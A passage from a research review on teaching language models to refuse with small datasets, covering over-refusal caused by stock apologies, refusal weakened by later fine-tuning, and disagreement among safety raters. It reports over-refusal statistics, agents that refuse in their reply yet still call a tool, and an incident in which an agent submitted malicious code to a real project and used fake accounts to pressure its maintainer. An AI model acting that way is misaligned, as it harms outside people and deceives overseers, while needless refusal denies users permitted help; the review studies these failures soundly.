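| Most new features per word | 6.4 | 2.2 | 17.3 | 10.0 |
| As few features as possible | 6.8 | 2.3 | 26.4 | 21.8 |

Li and colleagues take the last row as evidence that coverage matters. That seems right for disguised requests, where both methods that maximised coverage did much better than the one that minimised it. But on plain requests, the selection with the least coverage did better than a random one and almost as well as the best, so broad coverage may be unnecessary when a request is openly harmful. That would also explain why small random samples do so well on plain requests.

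### Adding harmless look-alikes

The other half of Less is Safer consists of harmless requests that look harmful. One model rewrites a harmless request to make it sound more dangerous. If a safety classifier doesn't flag the rewrite, the model makes it sound more alarming. If the classifier does flag it, a second model decides whether it is really harmful, and if so, the first model tones it down. Another model writes a reply that answers the harmless part and avoids any real risk.

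Li and colleagues compared training sets of 2,400 examples with different contents. The percentages are averages over several benchmarks.

| Contents of the training set | Unsafe replies | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests only | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Harmless look-alikes only | 27.4% | 18.1% |
| Half of each | 4.4% | 27.7% |

Replacing half of the harmful requests halved over-refusal but doubled the small share of unsafe replies. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of error is. Li and colleagues rank datasets by a combined score that weights the two error rates equally. Less is Safer scored better than all the larger datasets in the comparison, but a random 2,400 examples from TRIDENT-Edge led to fewer unsafe replies.

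*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) similarly tries to reduce over-refusal by replacing general harmless examples with harmless ones that match the cues in the harmful requests.

### A thousand examples for reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, often refuse harmful requests less reliably than ordinary chat models. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned five reasoning models on 1,000 such requests, each followed by a chain of thought that referred to a written safety policy, and then a reply. The average share of safe responses on four benchmarks rose from 35.8% to 90.3% for the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) and from 68.4% to 96.1% for the largest (32 billion).

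The quality of the examples seemed to matter more than their number. A 7-billion-parameter model responded safely 67.1% of the time when trained on 1,000 random examples from an older dataset called SafeChain, 70.6% with all 40,000, and 93.3% with STAR-1. The two datasets differ in several ways, but Wang and colleagues also tried 1,000 examples from their own pool that GPT-4o had scored lower for quality, and the model responded safely 83.9% of the time.

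Training on STAR-1 made the models over-refuse, so Wang and colleagues added 915 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. On XSTest, with partial refusals counted as half, over-refusal fell from 31.1% to 21.9% on average across two models. But unsafe responses rose from 6.0% to 9.7%, a trade-off that also appeared in the Less is Safer experiment.

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, selected 700 training examples from a pool of 40,000, giving priority to requests where the model's internal signs of refusal faded most just before it answered. Training on the 700 reduced the rate of harmful responses from 19–38% to 3–6%, depending on the model and the benchmark. Training on all 40,000 reduced it to 1–2.5%, so the small set removed most of the harmful responses but left two to six times as many as the full set did. The main comparison did not include a model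 trained on 700 random examples, so it is unclear how much of the reduction was due to the selection.

Training on even 1,000 examples can considerably damage a model's other abilities. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a reasoning model called s1.1-7B on STAR-1, and its average accuracy on science, mathematics and general knowledge fell from 57.8% to 40.7%. In Wang and colleagues' own tests, the average fell by no more than three percentage points. Some of the difference may come from the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Xie and colleagues used a rate five times as high. They attribute the drop in accuracy to a mismatch between the training replies and the model's own way of writing. When the model first rephrased the replies in its own words, accuracy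 recovered to 44.1%, and with another dataset it rose from 18.5% to 48.7%.

### Why so few examples are enough

The most plausible explanation is that pretraining already gives the model a concept of a harmful request, and fine-tuning only has to connect this concept to refusing. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed a general version of this idea, the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, in which a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and fine-tuning teaches it which style to use with people. Under the bounds described earlier, a rule as short as "refuse if harmful" needs few examples.

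The mixed training set in the Less is Safer experiment supports this explanation. A model that reacted only to alarming words would either refuse the harmless look-alikes or comply with the harmful requests. The model trained on both kinds of request kept unsafe replies to 4.4% and roughly halved its over-refusals, so it must have made some use of what the requests meant. The 2,400 examples seem too few to have taught it so much about fraud, weapons and abuse from scratch. The models' safe opinions in Bianchi and colleagues' experiment also support this explanation.

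The most striking results are weaker evidence than they seem that a few examples can teach refusal. Xie and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to make s1.1-7B refuse effectively, and suggest that safety training mainly activates knowledge the model already has. But s1.1-7B is descended from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model that responded safely to 82.8% of the same tests before reasoning training reduced this to 38.3%. The ten examples may have only restored refusal behavior that the model lost during that training.

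In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) used a single example to restore refusal in models damaged by harmful fine-tuning. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs raised its compliance with malicious instructions from 1.5% to 95.5%. Training it for ten rounds on one short refusal to explain how to bypass security checks then lowered compliance to 0%. They found that safety examples push the model's parameters in only a few main directions, nearly opposite to those of the harmful training, so one example can undo much of the damage. Because the models had already learned to refuse before they were damaged, the experiments do not show how few examples are needed to teach refusal initially. The main tests of usefulness covered tasks such as writing database queries and solving school mathematics problems, which would not reveal whether the repaired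 models refused too many harmless requests.

Pham and colleagues' results also suggest that earlier training matters. After training with 100 random safety examples, the pretrained version of Llama 3 had an average harm score of 1.80, while the version Meta had already trained as an assistant scored 0.83.

Li and colleagues avoided most of this problem by starting from models without safety training. Their results are therefore better evidence that a few thousand examples can establish refusal in the first place. But recent pretraining text probably includes many conversations in which a chatbot refuses a request, and the models may have learned to refuse from that text, along with the concept of harm.

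Another possibility is that the models learn a cruder rule. "Refuse anything that sounds dangerous" is also short, also takes few examples to learn, and works well on plain harmful requests. The 56.5% over-refusal rate after training on harmful requests alone is what one would expect from such a rule. Look-alikes reduced that rate, but the model still refused more than a quarter of the harmless test requests. It probably used a mixture of meaning and surface cues. (The wording of the training refusals can also affect where a model draws the line, as the next section explains.)

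An experiment in STAR-1 also casts doubt on the idea that the examples only activated existing knowledge. If they had, removing the chains of thought and keeping the replies should have made little difference. When Wang and colleagues did this, the share of safe responses fell only from 94.6% to 89.5% for a model with 8 billion parameters, but from 90.3% to 54.1% for one with 1.5 billion. The smaller model may have learned something from the reasoning itself, or the missing reasoning may have clashed with its usual output format. None of these experiments varied the pretraining, so they cannot show how much of the concept the models learned during it.

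### The work behind a small dataset

The number of training examples is a poor guide to how much work it took to make them. The table shows where the safety examples in five of these studies came from and what people did by hand.

| Study | Safety examples used | Source of the requests | Writer of the replies | Work by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 13 | The researchers | The researchers | Wrote all 13 replies |
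| Bianchi and colleagues | Up to 2,000 | Questions from an Anthropic dataset | GPT-3.5-turbo | Reviewed the replies |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,000 | 529,816 instructions from 18 sources | DeepSeek-R1 | None in the filtering |
| Li and colleagues | 2,400 | Two datasets, of about 19,000 and 80,000 | Gemini 3.0 Flash, for the look-alikes | Checked 200 look-alikes |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 | 256 harmful instructions | Llama 2 7B Chat | None in the selection |

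STAR-1 contains only 1,000 examples, but they were filtered from a much larger set. Wang and colleagues started with half a million instructions and removed duplicates, leaving 40,961. GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories of harm, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a chain of thought and a reply for each, and GPT-4o scored the results. Only 2,368 received full marks on all three criteria, and the researchers selected 1,000 of these, balancing categories and sources. A person scoring one reply a minute would have needed about 680 hours to score all 40,961.

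Very few of the labels and replies were made by hand. People wrote 13 refusals for LIMA. For Less is Safer, one professional annotator checked 200 of the look-alikes and accepted 91% of them. If the rest are similar, about 110 of the 1,200 look-alikes are unsuitable because they are either actually harmful or don't look risky. Bianchi and colleagues did more by hand, reviewing the replies for a set of 2,000.

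Human judgement enters these datasets in other ways. Crowd workers wrote many of the original harmful questions, and STAR-1's policies draw on usage rules from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. The models that wrote the replies had also been through safety training, so a small dataset can pass on the results of a much larger one. These experiments show that a few hundred or a few thousand well-chosen examples can teach refusal, but not that a few hundred human labels could do so without the use of other models.

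Most of the test results also depend on automatic judges, which make mistakes. Bianchi and colleagues' harm scorer, trained only on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies, often rated ordinary helpful answers as harmful. In Xie and colleagues' tests, the model trained on STAR-1 was safe 98.4% of the time on three benchmarks that used one judge, but 17.1% of its replies were harmful on a fourth benchmark that used a different judge. The requests also differed, so the judges may not be the only reason for the gap. Still, a difference of one or two percentage points between training sets is weak evidence that one is better.

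## Tests and incidents that show where learned refusal is drawn wrongly

Models that learn refusal from a few hundred examples often react partly to alarming words instead of to what a request means. One reason is that most of the training refusals open with a stock apology, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", before explaining what is wrong with the request. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) separated the apology from the explanation and found that the apology causes many of the refusals of harmless requests.

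### What the stock apology teaches

Kim and Kim took four pretrained models that had no chat training and fine-tuned each on 1,024 general examples and 256 of Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples. They used another language model to edit the 256 refusals, making several versions of the dataset with the same requests but different parts of the replies. They then tested the models on two sets of plainly harmful requests (AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct) and two sets of harmless questions that look harmful (the safe half of XSTest, and OKTest). The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B complied.

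| Form of the 256 refusals | Harmful, AdvBench | Harmful, MaliciousInstruct | Harmless, XSTest | Harmless, OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology and explanation | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Apology only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| Explanation only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Explanation that names the requested action | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |

On AdvBench, the model complied with 2% of harmful requests whether the refusals it was trained on contained both an apology and an explanation or only the explanation. On XSTest, removing the apology raised compliance with harmless questions from 39% to 71%, or about 80 more of the 250 questions. For example, the model trained on both parts would not explain how to blow up a balloon, but the explanation-only model did. When asked how to blow up a house, the explanation-only model replied that this is illegal and dangerous.

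Every version of the dataset had the same requests and the same judgements about which to refuse, so neither the number of labels nor their coverage can explain the difference.

Dropping the apology makes models slightly less safe. Compliance with MaliciousInstruct prompts rose from 2% to 6%, and from 3% to 12% for a Mistral model with 512 safety examples. The automatic judge also counted any disclaimer or word of caution as a refusal, so the figures for harmless questions look worse than they would to a user.

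Kim and Kim then increased the number of safety examples. The table shows how often the Llama model complied with XSTest's harmless questions.

| Safety examples | Apology only | Apology and explanation | Explanation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48% | 39% | 71% |
| 512 | 32% | 37% | 75% |
| 1,024 | 24% | 36% | 71% |
| 2,048 | 16% | 35% | 70% |

When the training refusals contained only apologies, adding more examples made the problem worse. The 1,792 extra refusals lowered compliance with harmless requests by 32 percentage points and compliance with harmful ones by about two, since it was already very low. In the other three models, compliance with harmless requests fell by 10 to 15 points. Explanations did not fully prevent the decline in these models. In the Qwen model, compliance after explanation-only training fell from 65% to 54%.

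### Why a fixed opening misleads

A language model writes its reply one token at a time. If every refusal in the training examples opens with the same words, the model chooses between refusing and helping when it writes the first word. It can then fit the examples by relying on any feature of the request that predicts this opening, such as a single risky word. That word is less useful for predicting a refusal that opens with an explanation, because the explanation has to begin with something about the request itself.

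Three variations support this account. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every explanation, compliance on XSTest fell from 71% to 44%, although the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. Replacing the stock apology with 15 different wordings raised compliance from 39% to 55%, and moving the apology to the end of the reply raised it to 60%. A fixed opening therefore causes much of the drop in compliance, whatever its words mean.

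The researchers also tried to plant a cue. For each of five risky words, they added the apology only to refusals of requests containing that word, about 51 of the 256, and tested the models on 50 harmless questions per word. When they paired the apology with "shoot", compliance with harmless questions about shooting fell from 88% to 72%, while compliance didn't change for "drug" or "steal" and fell by one question for "kill". When they paired it with "kill", compliance with harmless questions about killing fell by only three questions, or six points. Compliance with questions about money fell from 60% to 42% even when they paired the apology with a different word, so part of the effect was not specific to the planted cue.

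Kim and Kim measured how each word in a harmless question affected the start of the Llama model's reply. They inspected 79 XSTest questions by hand. After training on both parts of the refusal, the influential words were isolated risky words in 61% of cases and words with no relevant meaning in another 30%. After explanation-only training, they were meaningful parts of the question in 99% of cases.

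The effect appears even with two safety examples and no fine-tuning. Kim and Kim put two refusals and three ordinary exchanges in the prompt of the pretrained Llama model. The model complied with 81% of XSTest's harmless questions when the refusals contained only explanations, but with 52% when they also contained apologies. It complied with at most 6% of harmful requests in either case. These results fit the view that a model learns most of its concept of harm in pretraining, and they show that the wording of just two refusals can strongly affect which requests it refuses.

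### Refusing in words while acting

All these tests score written replies, but many models now act as agents that open web pages, send messages or run code. Refusal examples are usually text, so the refusal they teach may not carry over to actions. In Bianchi and colleagues' experiment, changing a question into an instruction weakened refusal, and going from writing to acting is a bigger change.

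In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven chat models a tool that fetches a web page. In each test, they gave the model a web address and asked it to use the page for one of 296 harmful purposes. In a matching harmless test, they asked it only to summarise the same page. All seven models fetched the page for at least 95% of the harmless requests, but the rate for the harmful ones ranged from 7.8% to 89.9%.

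In 33.6% of the harmful requests that led to a tool call, the models refused in their reply but fetched the page in the same turn. For two of the models, the share was nearly half. Someone who read only the replies would have counted these as refusals.

The harm would come from what a model wrote after fetching a page, not from the fetch itself, which here returned only stored copies. After models called the tool, an average of 74.5% of their replies to harmful requests were harmful. Mistral-7B rarely called the tool, yet it gave harmful replies to 67.2% of the requests, mostly using what it had learned in training.

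Nawal and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with helpful replies. None of these examples involved a tool, and none of the 80 harmful requests appeared among the 296 in the test. The table shows how often the models called the tool.

| Model | Harmful requests, before | Harmful requests, after | Harmless requests, after |
|---|---|---|---|
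| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | 50.7% | 99.0% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5% | 29.7% | 94.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% | 28.4% | 95.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2% | 28.0% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In the first three models, 80 written refusals considerably reduced harmful tool calls and barely affected harmless ones. This shows that refusal can carry over from text to actions, although these models still fetched the page for 28% to 51% of harmful requests. Granite and Mistral-7B stopped using the tool altogether, even for harmless requests, and Qwen got stuck repeating tool calls.

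Nawal and colleagues exclude the last three models from their comparison as failures of the training recipe. That is reasonable for testing whether refusal can transfer at all, but for a developer with 80 refusals and one attempt, three clean successes out of seven is the more relevant figure. The researchers trained each model only once, so some of the failures might not happen again. They also reused eight short refusals for all 80 harmful requests. Kim and Kim's results suggest that such repetition encourages over-refusal, but nobody has tested whether it caused these failures.

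Most of the models seem to call the tool based on what the person wants done as well as the topic. For 147 of the requests, the researchers had a language model replace the harmful topic, the requested action or the extra detail with something neutral. A neutral action raised the rate of calls by 19 percentage points on average, and a neutral topic raised it by eight. When the request kept the harmful topic but had a protective or educational purpose, six of the seven models called the tool almost every time. The rewrites changed the wording along with the meaning, so they can't show whether the wording or the meaning mattered.

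### An agent that judged an attack harmful and carried it out

A real incident shows a wider gap between a model's statements and its actions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether new models could carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026 it gave several models the task of retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had access to the open internet, with some safety filters switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports nine such runs among the 43 by Anthropic's model, Claude Mythos 5.

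In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the exercise, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that no harm resulted.

The Mythos 5 incident is evidence that a model can judge an act correctly when asked and still carry it out. It can't be used to estimate how many labels a model needs, because Mythos 5 did not learn its limits from a few examples.

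Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident from just before the model submitted the code, when it was working from a summary of its progress. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet connection was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns in a simulation, in which another program supplied the responses and nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

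About four additions were enough for Mythos 5 to answer, more often than not, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but with all 16 it still attacked in every run.

The model attacked much less often, in three of 25 runs, when the summary also had a section telling it not to attack. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Mythos 5 mostly obeyed a prohibition written for this case, but did not apply the general one that its own answers implied.

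Its written reasoning gives some idea of how this happened. Mythos 5 often concluded, frequently on weak evidence, that the maintainer was a simulated character. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. In other runs, the question of whether the maintainer was real hardly came up. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of attacking runs included reasoning about harm to real people.

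Six of the seven models in this comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked even when they stated that doing so would cause harm. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, possibly because it more often suspected that it was being tested. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions also depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

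The replays were simulations, so a model that noticed this had some reason to treat the maintainer as fictional. Järviniemi and colleagues left out the results for GPT-6 Astra because it noticed the simulation too often. This makes it hard to apply the attack rates from the replays to real use. The original attack has no such excuse, because the maintainer and the internet were both real.

### Refusal that weakens with later training

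Even when a model refuses the right requests, later training can change what it refuses. Companies often fine-tune a finished chat model for a particular job, using examples that contain nothing harmful and no refusals. Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, trained the chat model Qwen2.5-3B on 2,000 school mathematics problems. Its accuracy on such problems rose from 58.2% to 68.4%, but its refusal rate on 420 harmful prompts fell from 95.5% to 81.0%, averaged over five runs.

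Refusals of harmless prompts also fell, from 19.8% to 7.3%. The gap between the two refusal rates, a rough measure of how well the model separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, shrank by only two percentage points, from 75.7 to 73.7. Most of the change was therefore a general drop in refusals.

How much refusal is lost depends on both the model and the new data. Llama-3.2-3B still refused 97.8% of harmful prompts after the same mathematics training, but only 49.6% after training on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and helpful replies. Kim and Kim mixed Alpaca examples with refusals in a single training set, and their models still refused nearly all plainly harmful requests. The studies used different models and settings, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it would make sense to include some refusals in any later training set.

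Heimann and Jacob reduced the loss of refusals in another way. Ordinary fine-tuning weights every piece of text equally, so the final answer to a mathematics problem, about 5% of the text, has little influence compared with the working. When they gave the answers and the working equal total weight, the model refused 85.7% of harmful prompts instead of 81.0%. This recovered about a third of the loss and left accuracy almost unchanged. They don't expect the method to help with data like Alpaca, where most of the reply is worth learning.

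Other measurements suggest the loss is often temporary. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained four chat models on five harmless datasets and tested them on 1,840 unsafe prompts after each of five passes through the data. Harmful replies generally increased in the first two passes and then declined. Both models with 8 billion parameters ended close to where they started. Only the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, had a higher average rate of harmful replies at the end.

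Some apparent losses are also measurement errors. After training on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, models sometimes replied to harmful requests with a single letter or word. The automatic judge marked many of these useless replies as unsafe. A judge that checks only for refusals has a similar weakness, because a meaningless reply is not a refusal. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that a harmfulness judge and a compliance judge could disagree about the same model.

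### Four causes and how to tell them apart

Wrong or missing refusals look much the same whatever their cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. The gaps described in this section and the previous ones have four main causes.

| Cause | What happens | Test that can reveal it | Effect of more examples like the old ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases absent from the data | No example settles how to treat a certain kind of request | Requests of that kind, if anyone thinks of them | Little, unless one happens to be of the missing kind |
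| Misleading cues | The model responds to a word or phrase that went with refusals in training | Pairs of requests with similar wording and opposite meaning | Can make the errors more frequent |
| A new setting | The model refuses in the form it was trained on but not in another | The same request as a question and as a task | Some improvement, but unreliable |
| Later training | Refusal weakens as the model learns something else | The same requests before and after the new training | Can restore much of what the model lost |

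Cases missing from the training examples are the hardest to find. A random sample can easily miss a rare hazard, and test writers tend to overlook the same things as the people who wrote the training examples. Incidents can expose these gaps, but only after something has gone wrong.

To correct for misleading cues, developers need different examples rather than more of the same ones. They can add harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, or change the replies as Kim and Kim did. Changing the replies requires no new human judgements about which requests are acceptable.

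A new setting is in a sense also a case missing from the training examples, but it is much easier to handle because someone has already decided that the act is wrong. A developer can turn existing requests into tasks for an agent and train it on the correct actions. Nawal and colleagues recommend comparing this method with training on written refusals alone. Until someone does, it is unclear how many such examples an agent would need.

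The previous section described how a single refusal repaired models that harmful fine-tuning had damaged. Ordinary fine-tuning does less damage, so a few refusals should usually be enough to repair it, provided that somebody retests the model and notices the damage.

The causes can also combine, and the behaviour alone may not show which one is responsible. Mythos 5 gave the right answers when asked, so its attack was not due to a missing concept of harm. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its safety training may have generalised less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, which would make this a gap caused by a new setting. Training on such tasks may also have weakened restraint that an earlier version had. Järviniemi and colleagues did not try to settle the cause, because that would require details of how Anthropic trained the model. One useful test would be to run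 the same replay on versions saved at different stages of training, but only the developer has those versions.

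## Studies of disagreement among the people who label

Most of the sample sizes in earlier sections depend on every label being correct. But when two people label the same request they often disagree, and sometimes neither has made a mistake. A dataset with one label per case doesn't record this disagreement. In Feldman and colleagues' quadcopter experiments, for example, a single researcher judged which flights were unsafe, so the results don't show whether a second person would have halted the same ones.

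### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two people label the same 100 requests.

| | Second person: acceptable | Second person: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| First person: acceptable | 70 | 10 |
| First person: unacceptable | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 requests, but much of this could be luck. Each of them accepts 80% of requests, so two people labelling at random at that rate would both accept 64% and both reject 4%, and would agree on 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement $p_o$ exceeds the agreement expected by chance $p_e$, as a share of the largest possible excess:

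$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.375$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. If each person had rejected half of the requests, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. The lower figure reflects a real problem with rare violations. Of the 30 requests in the table that at least one person rejected, both rejected only 10, so what a model learned to treat as forbidden would depend heavily on whose labels it was trained on.

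Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of raters, even if some skip cases. Neither measure shows why people disagree.

### Four reasons for disagreement

The first reason raters disagree is error, such as a misread question or a careless click. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, found a systematic error in a set of rated chatbot conversations. Some raters marked a conversation as unsafe because the user had written something harmful, although the question was only about the chatbot's reply.

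Unclear instructions also cause labelers to disagree. In the same conversations, the chatbot sometimes changed the subject instead of refusing, and the instructions did not specify whether that was good enough.

A case can also be ambiguous even when the instructions are clear. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how people smoke meth. The question could be curiosity or a request for help, and the words alone don't show which.

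Raters also disagree because they have different values. Two raters may understand a cruel joke the same way and still disagree about whether a chatbot should tell it.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, call disagreement reducible if it shrinks when raters get more context, expertise or time, and irreducible if it doesn't. In practice, the causes of disagreement overlap. Oesterling and colleagues point out that clarifying a vague policy often means choosing between values, so better instructions may settle a dispute without changing anyone's mind.

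### Rating the same conversations dozens of times

Most datasets have one to five labels per case, which is too few to study disagreement. For *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) collected about 40 ratings for each of 990 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. The 96 raters lived in the United States and India and answered 24 safety questions about the chatbot's last reply. Four months later, the researchers repeated the study with 96 raters, 19 of whom had taken part in the first round.

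For about a quarter of the conversations, the votes were close to even, with 15 to 25 on each side. Small panels are unreliable in such cases. If 24 of 40 raters call a reply safe and 16 call it unsafe, three raters drawn at random will produce an "unsafe" majority 35% of the time.

Some raters also disagreed with themselves. Of the 19 who took part twice, 11 changed at least ten answers about the same conversations, and one changed 3,199. These counts cover many questions and are not rates, but they show that stable differences between people don't explain all the disagreement. The patterns between groups were clearer. Women's ratings resembled each other and differed from men's, and American raters agreed with each other more than Indian raters did.

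The two rounds became half of a public dataset called DICES, which Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) describe in *DICES Dataset*. The other half has 350 conversations, each rated by the same 123 Americans. The researchers recruited these raters to balance age and ethnicity, and later excluded 19 for careless work, leaving 104. A rating counted as unsafe if the rater answered "yes" to any of 16 questions. This rule magnifies mistakes, because a rater who wrongly answers "yes" to 1% of questions would mark about 15% of harmless conversations as unsafe.

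Agreement in DICES is low. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.24 for the dataset and finds that raters' demographics predict their ratings only weakly. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) finds that most DICES conversations do not polarise raters, unlike many comments in two datasets on toxicity and hate speech. These findings suggest that much of the disagreement is scattered across individuals rather than split between two camps.

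In-house safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and their verdict differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of them. In 30% only the expert label was "unsafe", and in 4% only the crowd's was. Taking the crowd's majority as the truth would therefore permit many replies that the experts would forbid. (The next section returns to expert and crowd labels in a production filter.)

### How stable the group differences are

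Raters from different groups do disagree about some conversations. In one, a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to wait. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 61 of 104 raters called the reply unsafe and 35 called it safe. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. With groups this small, the true gap could be anywhere from about 8 to 60 percentage points. The researchers also chose this conversation as an illustration, so it may not be typical.

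In their statistical model of all 1,340 DICES conversations, neither ethnicity nor gender had a clear effect by itself, but some combinations did. South Asian women were less likely than White raters to call a conversation safe, while East Asian women were less likely than White men to call one unsafe. Age had a strong effect, but the paper's text and one of its figure captions give opposite directions for it. The largest differences were between rounds of data collection, which used different raters and, in the last round, different conversations. A group difference found in one round may therefore not hold in the next.

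*Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to images. The researchers recruited 630 people, spread evenly over 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, to rate the harmfulness of 1,000 AI-generated images and the prompts behind them. Each image received about 32 ratings. Agreement averaged 0.25, partly because the researchers had favoured images that divided a panel of five experts.

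The average differences between groups were small. A randomly chosen woman gave a higher harm score than a randomly chosen man with probability 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The figure was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, and 0.503 for Generation Z compared with Generation X. After correcting for the number of tests, the researchers found that Black raters were the only broad group whose members agreed more with each other than with outsiders. This effect was strongest among younger Black raters.

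Even these gaps depended on what raters were asked. A later account of the project, *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), compares raters' own judgments of how harmful an image was with their guesses about how harmful others would find it. When raters guessed for others, the gender figure fell from 0.55 to 0.52 and the ethnicity figure from 0.57 to 0.53, so more than half of each gap disappeared.

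The crowd was stricter than the experts, the reverse of the pattern in DICES. For a quarter of the images, the crowd saw a problem but most experts did not. The choice of images may explain part of this reversal. For about three quarters of them, at most two of the five experts had seen a problem, so there were few images on which the experts could be stricter than the crowd.

### Inferring each person's rules

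Demographic averages reveal little about why a particular person objects to a reply. Asking annotators for their reasons is expensive, and people often can't explain their own decisions accurately. Oesterling and colleagues instead infer each annotator's implicit policy from the labels. Their program detects which of several hundred concepts a text contains, such as ammunition or a follow-up question from the chatbot. It then searches for simple rules that reproduce the annotator's labels, for example "unsafe if A and B are both present, or if C is". Comparing two people's rules shows where their policies differ.

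The researchers first applied this method to five language models acting as annotators. Every pair of models gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of the replies about drugs and weapons. The researchers then told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the method correctly identified the difference.

On DICES, the method revealed the misread question and the dispute about changing the subject. It also found differences between groups. For example, when a user claimed that the Earth is flat and the chatbot replied kindly, then changed the subject to Mount Everest, Millennials tended to call the reply unsafe, while older raters tended to accept it.

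The inferred rules are more useful for finding possible disagreements than for proving them. They reproduced only 71% to 83% of the five models' labels, so their error rate was higher than the rate at which the models typically disagreed with each other. A small difference between two sets of rules could therefore be the result of a poor fit. The rules show which conversations to read, but someone still has to read them.

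### Giving people and models a longer definition

Berlin and Swanda tried to remove disagreement by writing much more detailed definitions. Their definition of harassment is over 300 lines long, with required elements, exclusions, worked examples and rulings on edge cases. Human annotators and three models (GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1) used such definitions to label the same 392 conversations from a safety benchmark. The table shows the number of conversations per 1,000 in which a panel of three disagreed about whether the user had harmful intent.

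| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

The large gap for non-violent crime may come mostly from piracy. A rate of 301 per 1,000 means the human panel split on 118 of the 392 conversations. Berlin and Swanda describe about 100 similar cases in which users wanted to pirate copyrighted material, such as a film. The definition listed piracy as a crime, but in their example three of the four annotators did not flag it. Berlin and Swanda think this happens because people can't keep such a long document in mind and fall back on intuition. That is plausible, but a one-line reminder about piracy might have removed most of the gap.

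Detailed definitions also made models more consistent with each other on ordinary chatbot conversations. GPT-5.4 Mini and Opus 4.6 disagreed about intent in 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations when given a one-paragraph definition of harassment, and in 0.4 when given the long definition. Most remaining disagreements among the strongest models came from real ambiguities, with each model citing a different passage of the same document.

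### Whether models that agree are right

Labels can be consistent and still be wrong. The first version of the harassment definition excluded political criticism of public figures, so it missed 26 benchmark cases that the human labels counted as harassment. Many of these were requests to invent defamatory stories about named politicians, and all four annotators had flagged 23 of the 26. A later version still missed 48% of the cases that the human labels counted as harassment. Comparing the models with people exposed this problem, which more agreement between models would not have done.

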